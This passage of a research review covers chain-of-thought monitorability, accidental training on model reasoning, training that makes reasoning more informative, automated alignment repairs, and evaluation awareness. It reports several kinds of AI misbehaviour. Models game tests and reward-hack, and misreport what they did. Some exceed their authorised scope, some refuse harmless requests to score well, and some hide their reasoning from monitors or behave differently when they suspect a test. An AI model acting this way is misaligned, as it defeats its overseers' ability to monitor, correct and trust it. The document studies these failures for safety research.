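OpenAI later built a system to detect breaches of this rule, ran it on past training, and found that graders had seen the reasoning during parts of several recent models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the *trajectories*, the complete records of single attempts at a task.

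OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, since graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. It also found that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

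Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis, mostly agrees with it. Its reviewer says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have added about releasing these models. If seeing the reasoning had strongly influenced the graders, or if training had badly damaged monitorability in general, OpenAI's measurements should have shown it. They could still have missed a weak influence that added up over a very long training run.

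For example, suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals. Its monitorability score might not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be as informative as before. A monitor would probably still notice if the model later planned something harmful, but developers would have lost an early sign that it had such goals. The reviewer tentatively estimates a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind.

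Whether such rare cases matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which the affected grader would have scored up to 150 billion. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out that the reasoning had changed 1% of the scores, which would cover 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer says that could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability. In the power-seeking example the total would be only 150 million tokens, a tenth of what the review's own multiplication implies, so the argument is weaker there.

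OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, and the rewards were not enough to change those properties. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. However, a model might learn to leave out a rare admission faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident.

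How reassuring the analysis is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the most important questions after Redwood's first comments, but the reviewer says the analysis would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

A technical error at Anthropic affected a larger share of training. According to the company's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the error let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it changed how Mythos reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets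 or reason opaquely.

One of Anthropic's tests is evidence against a hidden code in the model's reasoning. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so the useful information was in the meaning of the text and not its exact wording. The test does not show whether the model leaves its intentions out of its reasoning on other tasks.

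Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. A separate error showed graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should avoid this.

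Redwood thinks Anthropic could have caught the largest error by inspecting 100 random inputs to its graders. If 8% of inputs contained the reasoning, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be about one in 4,000. The same inspection would miss the 0.01% error about 99% of the time. Redwood therefore also suggests an automated test in which developers change only the reasoning in a stored trajectory and check whether the reward changes. It estimates that building a process to catch most such errors would take a couple of person-weeks.

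In judging Anthropic, Redwood takes into account that the company's claims about the safety of Mythos do not rely much on monitoring the model's reasoning. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning text out of its own rewards. OpenAI's scan later showed that it had not fully succeeded either.

### How training changes reasoning that no grader reads

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not shield it from training, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (jacob_drori, lukemarks and colleagues, 2025) trained models against a monitor that saw only their outputs, and found that their reasoning also became less revealing. The paper suggests two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the answer depends on the text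 before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

Human raters can also introduce this pressure. Korbak and colleagues point out that seeing the reasoning may affect which answers raters prefer. A reward model trained on those preferences could then favour certain kinds of reasoning even though it reads only the answers.

Reused data can also shape a model's reasoning. Developers sometimes fine-tune a new model on transcripts from older ones, and it may inherit their reasoning habits, including any that came from accidental grading. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos on some older transcripts, which it had selected using filters with access to the reasoning. If such a filter removes transcripts in which a model admits to cheating but keeps those in which a model cheats without saying so, the new model learns from the less candid examples.

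Redwood considers it very plausible that reused data and training on outputs have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that accidental grading is not the main cause. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer, so training on answers also changes the reasoning.

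In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like, called *controllability*. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase the second. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI's earlier evaluation found that reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale then in use.

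Neither proxy measures monitorability itself. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding a monitor, according to Inc. Russia.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, when reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some simulated attacks Astra wrote no reasoning, so a monitor could see only its actions.

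OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid the monitor. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the system that raised those flags relied on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less.

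Hiding a model's reasoning from graders cannot stop the model's design from making that reasoning harder to monitor. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes data through the same layers more than once, allowing more computation between written tokens. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until models could do long calculations without writing anything a person could read. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

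Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account does not explain the difference or give the number of records. The Institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

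### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers might be able to make the reasoning more informative as well as protect it from training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a separate training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

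For each prompt, the model makes *n* attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. Let *p*(*i*, *k*) be the probability that the model gives to the output of attempt *i* after the reasoning from attempt *k*, and let *L* be the length of that output in tokens. The reward for attempt *i* is

$$\text{reward}(i) = \frac{1}{L}\,\ln\frac{p(i,i)}{\text{average of } p(i,1), \dots, p(i,n)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of the output after the model's reasoning from the same attempt. The bottom is the average probability of that output after the reasoning from each of the *n* attempts. Dividing by *L* keeps long answers from dominating.

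Suppose a model makes four attempts at a yes-or-no question, and one of them ends in "yes". The probability of "yes" is 90% after that attempt's reasoning, and 90%, 10% and 10% after the reasoning from the other three. The average of the four is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 50% after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the answer. Anwar and colleagues also cap the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

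Unlike a monitor's verdict, this reward does not depend on whether the behaviour is good. When a monitor supplies the reward, a model can earn it by behaving well or by writing reasoning that the monitor does not flag. With the mutual-information reward, a model that writes that it will cheat and then cheats can earn as much as one that writes that it will solve the problem and then solves it. Vague reasoning that could precede either answer earns little. The training uses no monitor, so the model also gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses.

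A developer could instead reward the model whenever a monitor judges its behaviour correctly, whether the behaviour is good or bad. Anwar and colleagues cite work led by MacDermott in which this produced only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model too little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

Mutual information also has a loophole. A model could invent a private code in which some harmless word always comes before "yes", and the reasoning would then predict the answer without helping a human reader. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how much training can change the outputs that follow from any given reasoning, which discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out. The limit works like a KL penalty, but it applies to the step from reasoning to answer and measures distance with the χ² divergence instead.

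### Results on three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which they had rewarded for short reasoning. A judge model rated whether the reasoning was understandable and contained every step needed to reach the answer. On difficult science questions, the reward for short reasoning had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of this small loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss.

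The other two models both misbehaved. One, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had been rewarded on Python problems for passing visible tests and avoiding detection by a monitor. It often wrote programs that passed those tests but failed hidden ones. The other, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent that denied known product defects. It had learned to do this through fine-tuning on invented documents, some of which also described a monitor reading its reasoning. The table shows what a separate monitor caught before and after the new training.

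| Model | Answers with misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour caught | Answers with undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding model, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Support agent, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Support agent, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

For the support agent, the percentages of answers refer only to questions about products that had a defect.

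The new training raised the coding model's base rate of good behaviour and also strengthened the evidence from a pass. In the odds formula used for MacDermott's scenario, training on a test could raise the base rate but was likely to weaken that evidence. Before the new training, the model did not cheat in about 14% of its answers, and the rate was the same among answers the monitor had not flagged, so a pass was no evidence that an answer was free of cheating. Afterwards, it did not cheat in 73% of all answers and 81% of unflagged ones, although some of these were honest attempts that failed.

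Without the limit on changes to the outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other answers, compared with 3.9% with the limit. The coding model also solved only 20.7% of the problems, compared with 48.6% with the limit.

The models behaved better even though the reward did not favour good behaviour. Anwar and colleagues think this is because the coding model had learned to cheat mainly after vague reasoning and still tended to write correct programs after clear reasoning. To test this, they gave the damaged model reasoning written by the retrained one. It solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the retrained model did with the same reasoning. Training had therefore mostly changed the reasoning, which in turn led to better programs. A model that was equally ready to cheat after clear reasoning might have learned only to cheat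 openly, which would make it easier to catch but no better behaved.

The method also helped a model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 separately on three sets of harmful requests. On one set, HarmBench, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the model would answer safely rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, with safe and unsafe answers given equal weight. The accuracy of a probe on the model's activations rose from 71.4% to 80.2%, although the training had not used a probe.

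The evidence comes from small or deliberately damaged models. All the coding runs started from a single damaged model, and attempts to turn two other models into support agents that hid their reasoning failed. Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to avoid a monitor. In some experiments the reasoning became about twice as long, which would make a model more expensive to run. On science questions, they found that the model with shortened reasoning was not meaningfully better at controlling its reasoning, after allowing for length. But they say no training objective can guarantee that a model won't selectively conceal something.

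## Alignment evaluations used to repair, filter and hold back models

An alignment evaluation can shape a model without supplying its reward. Developers can use the results to choose between training methods, remove data that would make the model worse, or cancel a release. In each case a person or another AI system decides what to do with the score, so the model gets little direct feedback about what the evaluation misses. But repeated use can make the evaluation less informative, as with a validation set.

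### Agents that search for repairs

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten known faults in language models. Four concern honesty: deception under pressure, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), hallucination and hiding uncertainty. The other six are complying with harmful requests disguised to get past the model's refusals (jailbreaks), obeying instructions planted in a document (prompt injection), revealing private information, social bias, power seeking and reward hacking.

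For each fault, the researchers picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents' attempts, then writes a short paper proposing a method. Monitor models check its code and reject any method that uses benchmark questions or copies a stronger model's answers. If they approve the method, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program returns the scores, and the agent never sees the test questions.

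One method for reducing deception repaired a model that accepted false statements in its prompt. The model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but when told to continue a document that named Sydney, it did so without correcting the error. The agent trained it on pairs of passages that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that it learned to affirm the true version and correct the false one. Training it to ignore all added text instead might also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions.

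Each fault has three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these figures, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap scores 40%, less than one that closes 50% on each, although the first method has a higher ordinary average. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore gains very little by closing the whole gap on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

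The researchers also reject a method if it clearly lowers the model's score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. This check catches only large losses, because each test has only 200 or 300 questions. All ten repairs passed it, although each lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### Two layers of held-out checks

For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents that tests the same fault in a different setting. For example, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection has the model use software tools, unlike the benchmarks the agents optimised. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

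The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set, so they also tested the models with Petri, which had played no part in any choice. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the target while a judge model scores the conversation. The repaired models behaved better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

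The repairs carried over to new tests only when the agents had several benchmarks to improve at once. When Chen and colleagues gave a team a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. The best methods from three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark barely changed the average score on unseen benchmarks. Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for this reason had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

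Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the agents' search for training methods may do little to make models safer. Petri's judge rates deception from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A model trained with one of the agents' worst methods got 8.1, one trained with a middling method got 5.4, and one trained with the winning method got 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults, which is too few to tell whether the gains stop or slow down. The small target models may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

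A monitor that read the agents' work and reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to keep the reviewer from recognizing it. None of the reported repairs came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

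### The comparison with human researchers

As a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The participants covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

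The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could see a score, change their method and try again, while the humans submitted a written proposal and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck. The researchers see the result as support for a division of labour, rather than as a direct contest. People would build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine those methods.

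A second experiment tested the human ideas more fairly. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human proposal and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could revise their methods, and they did about equally well.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described a simpler Anthropic repair system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. The newer study also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus, using only about 2,400 training examples. However, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% did not come from an independent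 check.

Anthropic's version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, argues that this work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a repair works. The retitled paper refers more cautiously to evaluations chosen in advance. People still have to choose those evaluations, and AI judges grade many of the answers. All the benchmarks and the final audit could still miss the same problem, giving the researchers the kind of false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear. The agents also have nothing to work on when a fault has no benchmark.

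### A repair that began with a diagnosis

A benchmark can show that a model misbehaves without showing why. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o for the cause of one kind of misbehavior. Earlier researchers had found that training the model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training the model on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. For instance, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

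They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Their diagnosis had four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training and recorded the average activity of 2.1 million features.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
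3. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment, then confirmed that weakening these ten reduced misalignment in the retrained models.
4. They looked at the texts that activated the ten features most strongly to work out what each one represents.

The most influential feature represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the retrained models. This suggests that the harmful training mostly made the model adopt a character it had already learned from its pretraining text, instead of teaching it many separate bad habits.

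If so, a little ordinary training might be enough to bring the usual character back. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. A developer could have tried this remedy without knowing about the feature, so the diagnosis helps explain why the remedy worked but may not have been needed to find it. Because the repair didn't train against the feature itself, developers can still use the feature as a check. In some cases, its activity revealed that a training method was causing misalignment before the model's answers did.

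### Removing data before training

Finding harmful data before training on it would avoid the need to repair the model. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset would change a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets from a collection of 32 and tested them for 16 faults. The test for each fault has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four. In a question about sycophancy, for example, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea.

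A fault counts as having emerged if the model picks the misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and by more than harmless data would cause. The forecaster estimates the probability of this from four numbers:

- how often the fault emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes a model towards this fault, according to an AI system that inspects the data
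- how strongly the data pushes towards whichever fault it encourages most
- how often the model picked the misaligned answers before fine-tuning

A simple statistical model combines them into a forecast. The researchers tested it on the five most capable models and on datasets it had not been trained on. Given a random case where the fault emerged and a random case where it didn't, the forecaster assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best of the leading language models achieved 65% when asked for a forecast directly. The forecaster's skill comes mostly from estimating how dangerous a dataset is, and it has little ability to predict how different models would react to the same dataset.

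To filter data, the researchers forecast each fault, then had a classifier model read every example and remove those that showed a fault with a high forecast. They repeated this until no forecast exceeded the level for harmless data. Without the forecast, the classifier caught 2% of the examples of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Giving it the forecast raised that share to 21%, while making the prompt more neutral instead raised it only to 9%.

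The main test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a widely used training set. They had already passed OpenAI's content filter, but forecast-based filtering removed 244 of them. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the share of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 faults. The last column shows the result of removing 244 conversations at random instead.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
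|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misaligned answers in all three models, but only Qwen's reduction was large enough to matter much. For GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random worked better than choosing which ones to remove, and the researchers have no tested explanation for this.

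### Why the behavioural gain is unclear

Chen and colleagues also audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, in 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns for each version of the data. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average concern score was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the two trained models is too small to distinguish from chance. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, filtering showed no benefit.

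The choice of model explains part of this. The unfiltered conversations had done little damage to GPT-4.1, so filtering reduced its misaligned answers by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and the audit had almost no improvement to confirm. When the researchers replaced 100 of the 1,000 conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen and 59% in Nemotron, again measured with the multiple-choice questions. A behavioural audit of those models would be a better test of whether the filter works.

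The forecaster also learned from the results of the multiple-choice test, so it learned which data makes a model pick a bad answer from a list. This may not be the data that makes a model behave badly in a long conversation. The researchers suggest training later forecasters on the results of audits or simulated use instead. They also point out that the forecaster rates a whole set of data, though the filter has to judge single examples.

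### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because of its evaluation results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

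According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had improved at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Training hard against laziness could plausibly make overreach worse, but OpenAI had not yet investigated what caused the decline.

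Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that OpenAI plans to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6. The rejected model's successor would therefore build on some of the same training, so the decision differs from simply accepting or rejecting a finished model.

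The tests were a held-out check on the October release, provided that OpenAI had not trained the model to pass them. If OpenAI runs them again on the successor, they will be a weaker check, because a developer who keeps retraining may eventually produce a model that passes even if the fault remains.

How much weaker the tests become depends on what OpenAI's engineers do with the results. If they learn only that the model failed and look for the cause elsewhere, they will still learn a good deal about the next version from the same tests. If they turn the failed conversations into training tasks, they will effectively have trained on the tests. Where they restart also matters. A few adjustments to the rejected version might hide the fault, which MacDermott assumes will happen. Going back to the base model and changing the reinforcement learning would at least avoid starting from a model that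 is known to deceive. In either case, OpenAI would learn more from new tests of honesty and scope that had not influenced the retraining.

### Models that reason about the test

Repairing, filtering and holding back models all depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in the two settings differ. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If it learns to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

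In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like an alignment test. They also found that this changed how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before it had received any safety training or practised on alignment tests.

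The 2026 study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya covers a broader habit they call *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it might be scored or monitored in ways the scenario doesn't mention. In one scenario, a model filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It considered lying to the board but worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. Metagaming increased during training in both capability and alignment tests, and longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

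The incentive in a scenario can affect how much a model thinks about being tested. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its release. The model's references to the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would prevent release. METR likewise concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

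Recognising a test does not always improve a model's results, because the model may misjudge which behaviour scores well. For instance, it might assume that obedience scores well on a test of whether it will refuse a dangerous instruction. In the survey scenario, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A bad result can therefore be as hard to interpret as a good one when the model recognises the test.

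Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of attempts that included it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the share with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers do not yet know how to tell whether this was a successful repair or whether the model learned not to write down what it was thinking about the test.

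Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that the cycle of testing and repair could favour models that look for signs of monitoring. Developers catch misbehaviour in real use, turn it into a test and work to improve the score. They are less likely to catch misbehaviour that occurs only when the model believes nobody is watching, so it can survive each round of repairs.

### Tests that resemble real use

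A developer can reject any repair that makes a model more aware of being tested. Chen and colleagues did this when their agents worked on larger models and on an early version of Opus 4.8. The rule works only if the developer can detect the awareness, which becomes harder if the model stops mentioning it.

Developers also try to make tests harder to tell from ordinary work. For the forecasting benchmark, a judge model discarded questions that no real user would plausibly ask. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, a tool that would use a few examples of a newly discovered fault to generate realistic tests for it, which the target model would struggle to recognise as tests. They have not tried such a tool.

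Developers can also test models using real deployment traffic. OpenAI searched samples of this traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding agents and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These rates come from different models and are not comparable. Real conversations contain no artificial scenario for the model to notice, but they include few of the rare, high-stakes situations that staged tests are designed to create. A model could also still behave differently where it expects no one to keep a record.

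Training a model directly against metagaming would carry the same risk as training against a deception detector. OpenAI is instead using models' written reasoning to test whether other methods of detecting metagaming work, while models still reveal enough metagaming in that reasoning for a comparison.
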